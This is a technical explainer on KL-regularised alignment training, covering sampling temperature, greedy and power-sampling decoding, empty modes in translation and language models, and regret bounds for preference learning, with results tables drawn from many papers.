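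Sharpening without any reward for correctness was unreliable. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to maximise its original log-probability, which is the T → 0 target. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.5% at the best checkpoint but 19.6% at the last, whereas training on correctness ended at 66.9%. The log-probability kept improving as accuracy collapsed, so the problem was the target rather than the optimiser. Accuracy fell because the model drifted towards very short answers, which are more probable. When the researchers computed log-probability over a fixed length, the final accuracy was 60.0%.

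On harder competition problems, with the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, whole-answer sharpening at generation time did worse than ordinary sampling. This does not necessarily conflict with the gains that Tomihari and Sato found. The covariance may well be positive when a model usually solves the problem and negative when its most probable answers are mostly wrong, though Mittal and colleagues did not measure it.

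### The cost of giving only one answer

The training objective includes a penalty for distance from the reference as well as expected reward. The identity used to derive the tilted policy shows that a policy π scores exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\ast})$ below the maximum of this objective. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls this shortfall the regret, and writes the factor as 1/β because its β is the inverse of the one here.

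For a policy that always answers $y$, the divergence reduces to $-\log\pi^{\ast}(y)$, so

$$J(\pi^{\ast}) - J(\text{always } y) = -\beta\log\pi^{\ast}(y).$$

The loss is smallest for the answer with the largest $\pi^{\ast}(y)$, so always giving the mode is the best deterministic policy under the training objective. At β = 1 in the running example, the loss is 0.916 for always answering A, 0.945 for B and 1.555 for C. C has the largest loss despite having the highest reward, because the reference produces it only 5% of the time and the KL penalty for always giving it outweighs its reward.

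The untrained reference policy loses only 0.209, so by this measure it is better than any deterministic policy. Mild cooling to T = 0.5 loses only 0.025.

These losses combine reward with the KL penalty, so they matter only to someone who accepts the penalty as part of the goal. If reward were the whole goal and contained no errors, always answering C would be the best policy. With the penalty included, that policy's loss falls from 0.330 at β = 0.5 to 0.023 at β = 0.25 and goes to zero as β does, so always answering C is near-optimal under both goals when β is small.

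Even the most probable long text has a very low probability, so the loss from always giving it depends heavily on β. If the mode of π\* has a log-probability of −100, always giving it lowers the objective by 10 units of reward at β = 0.1 and by 0.1 units at β = 0.001. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means winning 52.5% of comparisons, so at the smaller β the objective is nearly the same whether the policy always gives the mode or samples from π\*.

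### Problems with many steps

So far we have treated an answer as a single action. When an agent takes a sequence of actions, each one affects the situation (or state) it faces next, and the KL penalty applies at every step. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) study what happens in this setting as the weight of the penalty goes to zero.

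With finitely many states and actions, the penalised solutions provably converge to the optimal policy with the smallest KL penalty, provided that some optimal policy has a finite penalty. The single-action result is a special case because, among all distributions over the reward argmax set, the restricted reference has the smallest divergence from the reference, namely $-\log p$.

The proviso about a finite penalty is necessary. Jhaveri and colleagues give an example in which an action is any number between 0 and 1, the reference is uniform, and only the number ½ earns a reward of 1. The reference picks exactly ½ with probability zero, and tilting cannot raise that probability. The solution is therefore the uniform reference at every temperature, and its expected reward is 0, although a reward of 1 is available. In general, lowering the temperature recovers only the best performance achievable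 with a finite penalty, which they call reference-optimal.

An ordinary language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so the example doesn't literally apply to it. But an answer with a log-probability of −200 will never appear in training, so the effect is similar in practice.

Outside finite problems, the policies may not converge. The estimated long-run value of each action has an error proportional to the temperature, and the policy divides these values by the same temperature, so the error need not disappear. Jhaveri and colleagues avoid this by using two temperatures. They compute the values with a penalty weight σ and then build the policy from those values at a higher temperature τ, letting σ/τ go to zero (for example, σ = τ²). Both σ and τ correspond to β, not to the decoding temperature. If the reference always gives the best actions at least some fixed probability, the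 resulting policy converges in each state to the reference restricted to the best actions.

The two-temperature limit can differ from the ordinary one even when both exist. In a three-state example with a uniform reference, one state has two equally good actions. The policy in the ordinary limit always takes the same one, while the policy in the two-temperature limit takes each half the time.

For example, suppose a language model's reference policy begins an answer with token *a* or token *b*, each half the time. Every continuation of *a* earns the top reward, but only 10% of the reference's continuations of *b* do. If we keep only complete answers that earn the top reward, those beginning with *a* have weight 0.5 and those beginning with *b* have weight 0.05, so 91% of answers begin with *a*. The two-temperature method excludes a token only if it can't lead to the top reward. Both tokens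 can, so the method still picks each half the time, and after *b* it picks only continuations that earn the top reward.

Both policies earn the same average reward, but their risks can differ. In another example, one action earns a total of 2 for certain and another earns 4 or 0 with equal chances, so the choice among optimal policies determines how much the outcome varies. We can't tell from the convergence results how small σ and τ must be for a given accuracy.

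### Changing β after training

Developers usually look for a good β by training several models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to imitate a different β without retraining. For ideal policies, they prove that dividing β by any factor λ gives

$$\pi^{\ast}_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\left[\frac{\pi^{\ast}_{\beta}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]^{\lambda} = \pi_0(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^{\ast}_{\beta}(y)^{\lambda}.$$

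The ratio in brackets is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so raising it to the power λ multiplies the reward by λ and leaves the reference unchanged. Cooling to T = 1/λ would give $\pi^{\ast}_{\beta}(y)^{\lambda}$, without the factor $\pi_0(y)^{1-\lambda}$. Lowering β and lowering T differ only by that factor. In the running example with λ = 2, including the factor makes C the most probable answer, at 0.517, whereas omitting it keeps A the most probable and lowers C to 0.125.

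In practice, Liu and colleagues run the reference model and the trained model side by side. At each token, they add λ times the trained model's raw scores to (1 − λ) times the reference model's, and sample from the result. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, λ = 1 gives the trained model, and increasing λ approximates the effect of a smaller β. The method only approximates the formula because it rescales the probabilities at every token instead of once over complete answers. It also roughly doubles generation time and memory.

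To test the approximation, they trained a summarisation model at β = 0.1 and used λ between 0.5 and 10 to imitate values of β from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also trained separate models at those values. Another language model judged the results on 1,000 test prompts. The imitated and retrained models performed similarly, and some values of β below 0.1 gave better results than the original 0.1.

Raising λ further shows why the β → 0 limit is undesirable with a real reward model. In a test on rewriting lists of arguments as prose, λ = 2 reduced invented content, but at λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and produced stray fragments. Liu and colleagues attribute the copying to over-optimisation of an imperfect reward. When they asked a small chat model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and warned against the idea at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still warned against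 the idea, but the text was garbled.

Later work tries to remove the extra computation or extend the idea. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to reproduce the mixture, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) looks for an adjustable setting within one model. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which generate output by removing noise step by step.

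### Adjusting both: "temper and tilt"

If lowering β and lowering T have different effects, a developer could set the weight on the reference and the weight on reward independently. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do this at generation time with the family

$$p(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{a}\, e^{b\,r(y)},$$

where $a$ is their α and $b$ is their β, an inverse temperature. The two-temperature family above corresponds to $a = 1/T$ and $b = 1/(\beta T)$. Increasing $b$ alone leads to the highest-reward answers in the support. Increasing $a$ alone leads to the mode of the reference policy, which is a different limit from T → 0, where both weights grow together and the policy approaches the mode of π\*. In the running example at β = 0.5, the T → 0 limit is C, but increasing $a$ alone leads to A.

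Wang and colleagues tested the family on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, some with pictures. Each answer is a single letter, so they could compute every probability exactly, and cooling whole answers was the same as cooling token by token. Sampling from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most probable letter gave 66.1%.

They then added an artificial reward whose error rate they could control, and fitted $a$ and $b$ on 200 questions. When the reward was accurate, the best $a$ was close to zero, so the reference had almost no effect on the policy. When the reward was moderately accurate, the reference had more effect. When the reward picked the right answer less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for random guessing, the best $b$ was negative, because a high score had become evidence that an answer was wrong. Choosing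 answers by the reward alone was exactly as accurate as the reward itself. How far to go towards either limit therefore depends on the errors in the reward.

For longer answers, they drew up to 200 candidates from one model, the reference, and scored them with a weighted combination of four models, which they call a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP). They fitted the weights on 200 problems. They then either sampled a candidate with probability proportional to its exponentiated score or always took the top one. Because the candidates already come from the reference, the score leaves out one copy of the reference's log-probability. Taking the top candidate is therefore best-of-N with a combined reward, which resembles the β → 0 limit more than the T → 0 limit.

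The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaged over runs with 20 to 200 candidates. The last column shows the best result from best-of-N using either a single model's score or a plain sum of all four scores.

| Model that writes the candidates | One ordinary sample | Weighted random choice | Top weighted score | Best simple best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
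| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Taking the top score beat the weighted random choice for every model, but by less than 3 percentage points. Most of the gain over an ordinary sample came from scoring many candidates, which both methods do. For the weaker models, part of that gain comes from Phi-3.5-mini, a much stronger model that helps to score their answers. Phi-3.5-mini gained less than 3 points from the weighted methods, and simple best-of-N did slightly better. Wang and colleagues ran everything on one desktop graphics card and tested only small models on tasks with checkable answers, so it is unclear how much large commercial models would gain.

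## Does greedy decoding find the most probable answer?

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable answer, because it never compares complete answers. Even if the model has learned the tilted policy perfectly, greedy decoding can miss an answer that is both the most probable and the highest-reward. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the basic problem, which is that a very probable word may be reachable only by first choosing a less probable one.

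### From whole answers to next tokens

Call the beginning of an answer a prefix. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all answers that begin with the prefix $s$ gives $\pi_0(s)\,e^{V_\beta(s)/\beta}/Z$, where

$$V_\beta(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\big|\, y \text{ begins with } s\big]$$

is the soft value of the prefix. The average runs over all the ways in which the reference policy might continue. Dividing the probabilities of successive prefixes gives the rule for the next token $v$, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use to steer a model during generation:

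$$\pi^{\ast}(v \mid s) = \pi_0(v \mid s)\, e^{(V_\beta(sv) - V_\beta(s))/\beta}.$$

This is the tilt formula with soft values in place of rewards. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the soft value approaches the average reward as β grows and the maximum reward as β goes to zero. For example, if a prefix leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, its soft value is 1.43 at β = 1 and 1.93 at β = 0.1. Some earlier steering methods used the average reward at every β, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this doesn't generally produce the tilted policy.

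A model that writes one token at a time can still represent the tilt. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that each distribution over whole answers of limited length corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities. But the explicit conversion takes time exponential in the answer's length, so in practice a network has to learn to approximate the soft values.

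### How greedy decoding misses the mode

Take four two-token answers at β = 1. Three of them begin with *a* and one begins with *b*.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 | 0.3 each | 0 | 0.2 each |
| b1 | 0.1 | log 6 ≈ 1.79 | 0.4 |

The soft value is 0 for the prefix *a* and log 6 for the prefix *b*. The tilted policy therefore starts with *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks *a* and returns one of three answers that each have probability 0.2 and reward 0. It misses b1, which is twice as probable as any other answer and has the highest reward.

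The next-token probabilities in this example are exactly right and already account for future rewards. But greedy decoding compares tokens by the total probability of all the answers they lead to, whereas finding the mode requires comparing the most probable single answer each token leads to. Greedy decoding can therefore choose a token that leads to many moderately probable answers over one that leads to the most probable answer.

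The greedy output, the mode and the highest-reward answer can all be different. If 0.001 of reference probability moves from a3 to a new answer, c1, with a reward of log 100, then c1 has the highest reward, b1 is still the mode, and greedy decoding still begins with *a*.

Lowering β helps. In the original four-answer example, b1 is the mode for any β below log 6/log 3 ≈ 1.63, but greedy decoding finds it only below log 6/log 9 ≈ 0.82. More generally, greedy decoding always finds an answer that has more than half of the total probability, because each of its tokens must then have a probability above one half. If a single answer has the highest reward, with reference probability $p$ below one half and a gap of Δ to the next highest reward, this happens whenever

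$$\beta < \frac{\Delta}{\log\big((1-p)/p\big)}.$$

Below this value, the greedy output, the mode and the highest-reward answer are the same. If the best answer is rare under the reference, this limit is almost the same as the earlier limit for the mode alone. If several answers tie for the highest reward and the set of answers is finite, greedy decoding from the ideal policy still gives one of them when β is small enough, though not necessarily the most probable one.

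### Cooling tokens and cooling answers

The same mismatch appears at temperatures above zero. The table shows what happens to b1 as the decoding temperature falls with β fixed at 1.

| T | b1, whole answers cooled | b1, tokens cooled | Each *a* answer, tokens cooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.308 | 0.231 |
| 0.25 | 0.842 | 0.165 | 0.278 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |

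The last row assumes the decoder breaks ties at random. Lowering the temperature for each token, unlike lowering it for whole answers, can change which answer is most probable. Here, each of the three *a* answers is more probable than b1 below T ≈ 0.37.

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that cooling whole answers differs from cooling individual tokens, and they call the belief that the two are the same a common misconception. With α = 1/T, cooling whole answers gives a token a weight equal to the sum of $p(y)^{\alpha}$ over the answers $y$ that it can lead to. Cooling tokens sums $p(y)$ over the same answers and then raises the total to the power α, so the weight doesn't depend on how the total is divided among individual answers.

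Tomihari and Sato calculate the size of the difference. Suppose one token leads to $N$ equally likely continuations and another to $M$. The odds in favour of the first token are then $(N/M)^{\alpha-1}$ times as high when tokens are cooled as when whole answers are. In the example at T = 0.5, this factor is 3, since the odds of *a* against *b* are 2.25 when tokens are cooled and 0.75 when whole answers are. For unequal continuations, the general formula replaces the logarithms of $N$ and $M$ with Rényi entropies, a family of measures of spread. Since the correction depends on everything that might follow, no adjustment that uses only the next token's probabilities can reproduce it. The difference shrinks towards the end of an answer, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two rules coincide on the final token.

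### Sampling from the power distribution

Cooling whole answers gives a distribution proportional to $p(y)^{\alpha}$, called the power distribution. Nobody can compute its normalising constant for long texts, so Karan and Du sample from it approximately with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities.

Their sampler writes a block of 192 tokens at a time. After each block, it makes ten attempts at revision. In each attempt it picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there on, which turns the current text $y$ into a candidate $y'$. It accepts the candidate with probability

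$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\},$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. The candidate has a good chance if the model finds it more probable than the current text, after a correction for how easily the sampler proposes each of them. With enough attempts the method converges to the power distribution, but ten per block give only an approximation. Karan and Du set α = 4, which corresponds to T = 0.25, and estimate that the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

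They tested three small open models on MATH500, on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions). For comparison, they also trained each model on mathematics problems with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives accuracy.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Tokens cooled | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
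| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
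| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling did better than lowering the token temperature in every row, as expected if the difference between the two matters. But in eight of the nine rows, lowering the temperature alone gave more than half of power sampling's gain over ordinary sampling, and it takes no extra compute. Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is mostly due to poor training, since GRPO left that model worse than it started.

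Later work made sampling faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial answers in parallel and is 7 to 40 times faster, with equal or better accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons. Tomihari and Sato moved the extra computation into training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on power samples for 500 training problems. Sampled at a token temperature of 0.25, the fine-tuned model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 71.4% for power sampling from the original model and 68.3% for low-temperature sampling from the original.

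Approximating the power distribution more closely doesn't always improve accuracy. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) introduces a sampler that follows the distribution more faithfully than Power-SMC. The new sampler scored highest of any method on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (78.4%), but with the weaker Phi-3.5-mini it scored 43.6%, below Power-SMC's 46.6%. A form of best-of-N often matched or beat Power-SMC. These results fit the covariance rule, under which cooling helps only where probable answers tend to be good.

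Results differ on whether a model's probabilities help in choosing among finished answers. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports that they do not. In eleven measurements, the sampler's final weights favoured correct candidates no more than chance would, to within half a percentage point, and all of the gain came from discarding candidates while they were still being written. Yet when Tomihari and Sato drew four ordinary samples per problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 68.0%. The first test used candidates that had already survived a selection by probability, so there may have been little left for the weights to distinguish. The second test also corrected for length by averaging over tokens.

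### The link to reinforcement learning

Power sampling attracted attention partly because of a debate about what reinforcement learning does. If training on checked answers mainly makes a model favour answers that were already probable, cooling whole answers should produce much the same improvement without training. The near-ties with GRPO on MATH500 seemed to support this view.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on newer models and harder problems. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points. These gains are much smaller than those Karan and Du found, probably in part because the baseline already used a temperature of 0.6. Reinforcement learning raised each model's accuracy by about 13 points.

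On problems from the AIME, a hard high-school competition, there was no consistent gain from power sampling.

| Model and test | Greedy | Sampling at T = 0.6 | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
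| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

The greedy figures are noisy because they come from a single run on 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The gap to the trained models is more convincing.

Zhang and colleagues then let Qwen3-4B-Base write answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. After that opening, using the trained model's tokens at the later points of disagreement gave 18.4% accuracy, while using the base model's top tokens gave 14.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from tokens that greedy decoding of the base model would not choose.

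This doesn't quite refute the sharpening view. The power distribution can also favour a token that isn't the most probable next one, as b1 showed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds that the power distribution, too, departs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain points. The sampler may have failed to reach its target distribution on long solutions. Still, power sampling fell well short as a practical substitute for reinforcement learning on these problems.

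### Many texts, one conclusion

The most probable text can be wrong even when the policy is usually right, as in the earlier example with a thousand correct solutions. Lowering the temperature over whole answers can therefore favour a wrong result over a correct one whose probability is spread across many texts.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) show in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that this happens in practice. They drew eight solutions per problem from models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and chose a result by consensus, which for the mathematics and physics problems meant a vote. Then they weighted each solution as the power distribution with α = 4 would. The weighting lowered the score in seven of nine settings. The largest drop was from 34.1% to 15.7%, on competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

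In one setting they examined closely, the weighting raised the average probability of a correct result from 0.433 to 0.464. But the strongest wrong result gained even more, so the correct result's average lead over it fell from 0.132 to −0.072. A single draw would therefore have been correct more often, even though the vote got worse. The effect of a fixed α also varied greatly between problems, because it depends on how spread out the solutions' log-probabilities are.

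### When the mode is a bad text

Research on machine translation has shown that the true mode may not be desirable even when it can be found. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a way to compute the exact mode of a translation model. Each additional token lowers a text's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German.

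| Method | Missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU (similarity to human translations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

In a translation experiment, the most probable output was empty for over half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Greedy decoding produced usable translations only because it failed to find the most probable output.

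Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the problem is searching for the mode, rather than the model itself. The most probable translations together have so little probability that they call the mode "essentially arbitrary", while random samples reproduce many statistics of human translations well. An example from Aboulalaâ shows why the mode can be untypical. If each symbol in a sequence is independently A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise, the most probable sequence is all A's. But a sequence of 100 symbols has 20 B's on average, and the all-A sequence turns up about twice in ten billion draws.

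Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, add that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a fraction ε of the training data consists of ten bad texts. Each good abstract is so rare that a bad text becomes the mode once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. A random sample would almost never be one of the bad texts. Other kinds of noise can make the mode better than a random sample. If each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake, a random sample contains ten mistakes on average, but the mode contains none.

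They also computed exact modes for three 7-billion-parameter language models on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that were. Open-ended requests were the most likely to have an empty mode, as the argument about rare good answers predicts. They also searched for the most probable text of a fixed length, using a translation model and a small story-writing model. That text was nearly always fluent, although they could only search up to 12 tokens.

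Training also affects how often a translation model's most probable output is empty. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that these empty modes nearly disappeared after some changes to training, such as adding machine-made translations to the data. Dropping label smoothing, a technique that keeps some probability on every token, also reduced them drastically.

No comparable search of a current commercial model appears to have been published, so nobody outside the companies can say how often its mode is empty or otherwise bad. Such a search would require the model's full token probabilities and would have to cover much longer texts. The evidence from recent small models is indirect and mixed. Power samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were slightly longer than ordinary ones, at 679 tokens against 600, so moderate cooling did not push that model towards empty answers. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME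 tests, however, power sampling raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses ended in repetition. Answers in Mittal and colleagues' experiment drifted towards being very short, which is another warning sign.

Training with a KL penalty can remove an empty mode if the penalty is weak enough. Suppose the reference gives an empty answer once in a million draws, and the best full answer has a log-probability of −200. By the agreement condition, the full answer needs a reward advantage of about 186β to become more probable than the empty one. At β = 0.1 this is 18.6, which no realistic set of human votes would support. At β = 0.001 it is 0.19, which corresponds to 55% of votes favouring the full answer.

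## What does temperature-zero regret show about alignment training?

Kang's two papers analyze how quickly alignment training identifies the best answer. Under strong assumptions, mistakes about the top answer disappear much faster than errors in the rest of the tilted policy. A developer gets the full benefit only by letting the reward model choose the answers. A trained model that samples or decodes greedily may rarely give the highest-reward answer.

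### Two measures of error

Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward that a learner has fitted to human comparisons. Ideal training on $\hat r$ gives the learned tilted policy $\hat\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$. By the identity behind the tilt formula, its KL-regularised regret is

$$J(\pi^{\ast}) - J(\hat\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\ast}),$$

which is zero only if $\hat\pi$ gives every answer the right probability. Temperature-zero regret is the true reward lost by always giving the answer that the learned reward ranks first:

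$$\max_y r(y) - r(\hat y), \qquad \hat y \in \arg\max_y \hat r(y),$$

averaged over prompts. The table applies both measures to the running example at β = 1, where the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2.

| Learned rewards of A, B, C | Ranked first | Temperature-zero regret | KL-regularised regret | Average true reward of a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (correct) | C | 0 | 0 | 0.811 |
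| 1, 1, 2 | C | 0 | 0.121 | 0.481 |
| 0, 1.6, 1.5 | B | 1 | 0.080 | 0.780 |

When A's learned reward is too high by 1, C still ranks first and temperature-zero regret stays at zero, although random draws become much worse. When B ranks just ahead of C, temperature-zero regret rises to 1, but the policy as a whole changes less than in the first case. Even with the correct rewards and no regret of either kind, the policy gives C only 21% of the time.

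### Learning the whole policy

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies how fast KL-regularised regret falls as comparisons accumulate. In each round of the online version, the learner receives a new prompt and draws one answer from its current policy and one from the reference policy. A person says which is better. The learner then refits the reward to all comparisons so far and adopts the corresponding tilted policy.

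Earlier methods with similar guarantees adjusted the fitted reward for uncertainty. They raised uncertain rewards to encourage exploration when new data was arriving (optimism) and lowered them as a precaution when the dataset was fixed (pessimism). Wu and colleagues use the fitted reward without this adjustment, which is what "greedy" means in their title.

They prove that total regret over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $\log T$. With a fixed set of $n$ comparisons, regret falls at least as fast as $1/n$. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rates are no better than $\sqrt{T}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$.

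The faster rates arise because KL-regularised regret depends on the square of the reward error. If $e = \hat r - r$ is small, expanding the formula gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\ast}) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^{\ast}}(e)}{2\beta}.$$

Statistical errors usually shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so their squares shrink like $1/n$, and adding up $1/n$ over $T$ rounds gives roughly $\log T$.

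The KL penalty also makes deliberate exploration unnecessary. Because the tilt can change an answer's probability only by a limited factor, the learner keeps trying everything the reference would try. But this protection weakens quickly as β falls. In the offline guarantee, the number of comparisons that suffices is proportional to $(6/\beta)\,e^{1+2/\beta}$, which is about 121 at β = 1 and 79 billion at β = 0.1. The number also depends on the desired accuracy, the size of the reward class and how well the data cover the reference's answers. These are upper bounds, and real training may need far fewer comparisons. Still, we can infer little about training at a small β from the logarithmic rate alone.

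The same rates hold when preferences don't come from reward scores and the target is instead the equilibrium of a game between two policies. In simulations with six possible actions, Wu and colleagues found that the greedy learner's regret grew at much the same rate as that of optimistic learners, though its total was slightly higher.

### Learning only the top answer

Suppose one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, so it wins 73% of comparisons, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. After $n$ comparisons, the learner can rank them wrongly only if the better answer has won no more than half. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most $e^{-0.107n}$, which is less than one in 40,000 at $n = 100$.

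The estimate of the gap's size is still imprecise. At β = 1, the learner's expected KL-regularised regret is about $1/(2n)$ after $n$ comparisons, or 0.005 after 100. Doubling the data halves this regret but squares the bound on the probability of a wrong ranking. Over $T$ rounds, the expected number of wrong rankings stays bounded, whereas cumulative KL-regularised regret grows like $\tfrac12\log T$.

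The order reverses when the answers are close in reward. With a reward gap of 0.1, the better answer wins only 52.5% of comparisons, and after 400 comparisons the ranking is still wrong about 16% of the time. Expected temperature-zero regret is about 0.016, roughly 13 times the KL-regularised regret of 0.00125. So finding the top answer is easier than learning the policy only when the best answer is clearly ahead.

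According to Kang's summary, in ordinary alignment without personalisation, the total temperature-zero regret of greedy online training stays bounded however long training runs. With a fixed dataset, the regret falls exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. Kang's theorems assume that the true reward is among those the learner can fit (realisability). They also assume that this class of rewards is compact, which means that, for any given accuracy, finitely many of them approximate all the rest. Every reward in the class must also have a unique best answer to each prompt, ahead of the others by at least a fixed margin.

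The margin produces the fast rates as follows. Two rewards that differ by less than half the margin on every answer must rank the same answer first. A reward with the wrong top answer therefore differs noticeably from the truth, and by compactness it predicts human choices worse than the truth does by at least some fixed amount γ. The learner picks such a reward only if chance in the data outweighs γ. For pairwise comparisons, and centred rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the probability of this is at most

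$$2N_\gamma\, e^{-cn}, \qquad c = \frac{\gamma^2}{128\,(\log 2 + 2B)^2},$$

where $N_\gamma$ is the number of rewards needed to approximate the class. Multiplying by the largest possible loss gives the offline result. In the online case, the probabilities for successive rounds form a geometric series, which has a finite sum.

That sum can be very large. Online comparisons come from the tilted policy instead of the reference, so the proof must replace γ with $e^{-4B/\beta}\gamma$. With $B = 1$, β = 1 and γ = 1, the bound on total regret exceeds 9 million units of reward. Each answer can lose at most 2 units, so the theorem improves on this obvious limit only after more than 4.6 million rounds of training. At β = 0.1, the constant $c$ is smaller by a further factor of about 10³¹.

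The assumptions are a bigger limitation than the constants. Realisability means that, with enough data, the learned reward ranks the truly best answer first. This assumes away the main reason for a KL penalty, which is that reward models can stay wrong however much data developers collect. The margin assumption is also doubtful for text, because a good answer usually has paraphrases that are almost exactly as good. Kang defends it by suggesting that imperceptible differences in quality can count as no difference, but then the paraphrases would tie. Because the theorem needs a unique best answer, all of them would have to be treated as a single answer.

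### The simulation

Kang tested the prediction on Wu and colleagues' simulated problem, replacing their measure of regret with temperature-zero regret. Each prompt is a list of five numbers, and the reference policy gives the six possible actions equal probability. In 50 online runs of 200 rounds at each of three training temperatures (β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3), average temperature-zero regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100, and the cumulative curves then flattened.

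For the offline test, Kang averaged 200 runs and fitted two curves to the regret between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. On a logarithmic scale, an exponential decline fitted better than a $1/n$ decline, with an R² of 0.875 against 0.656.

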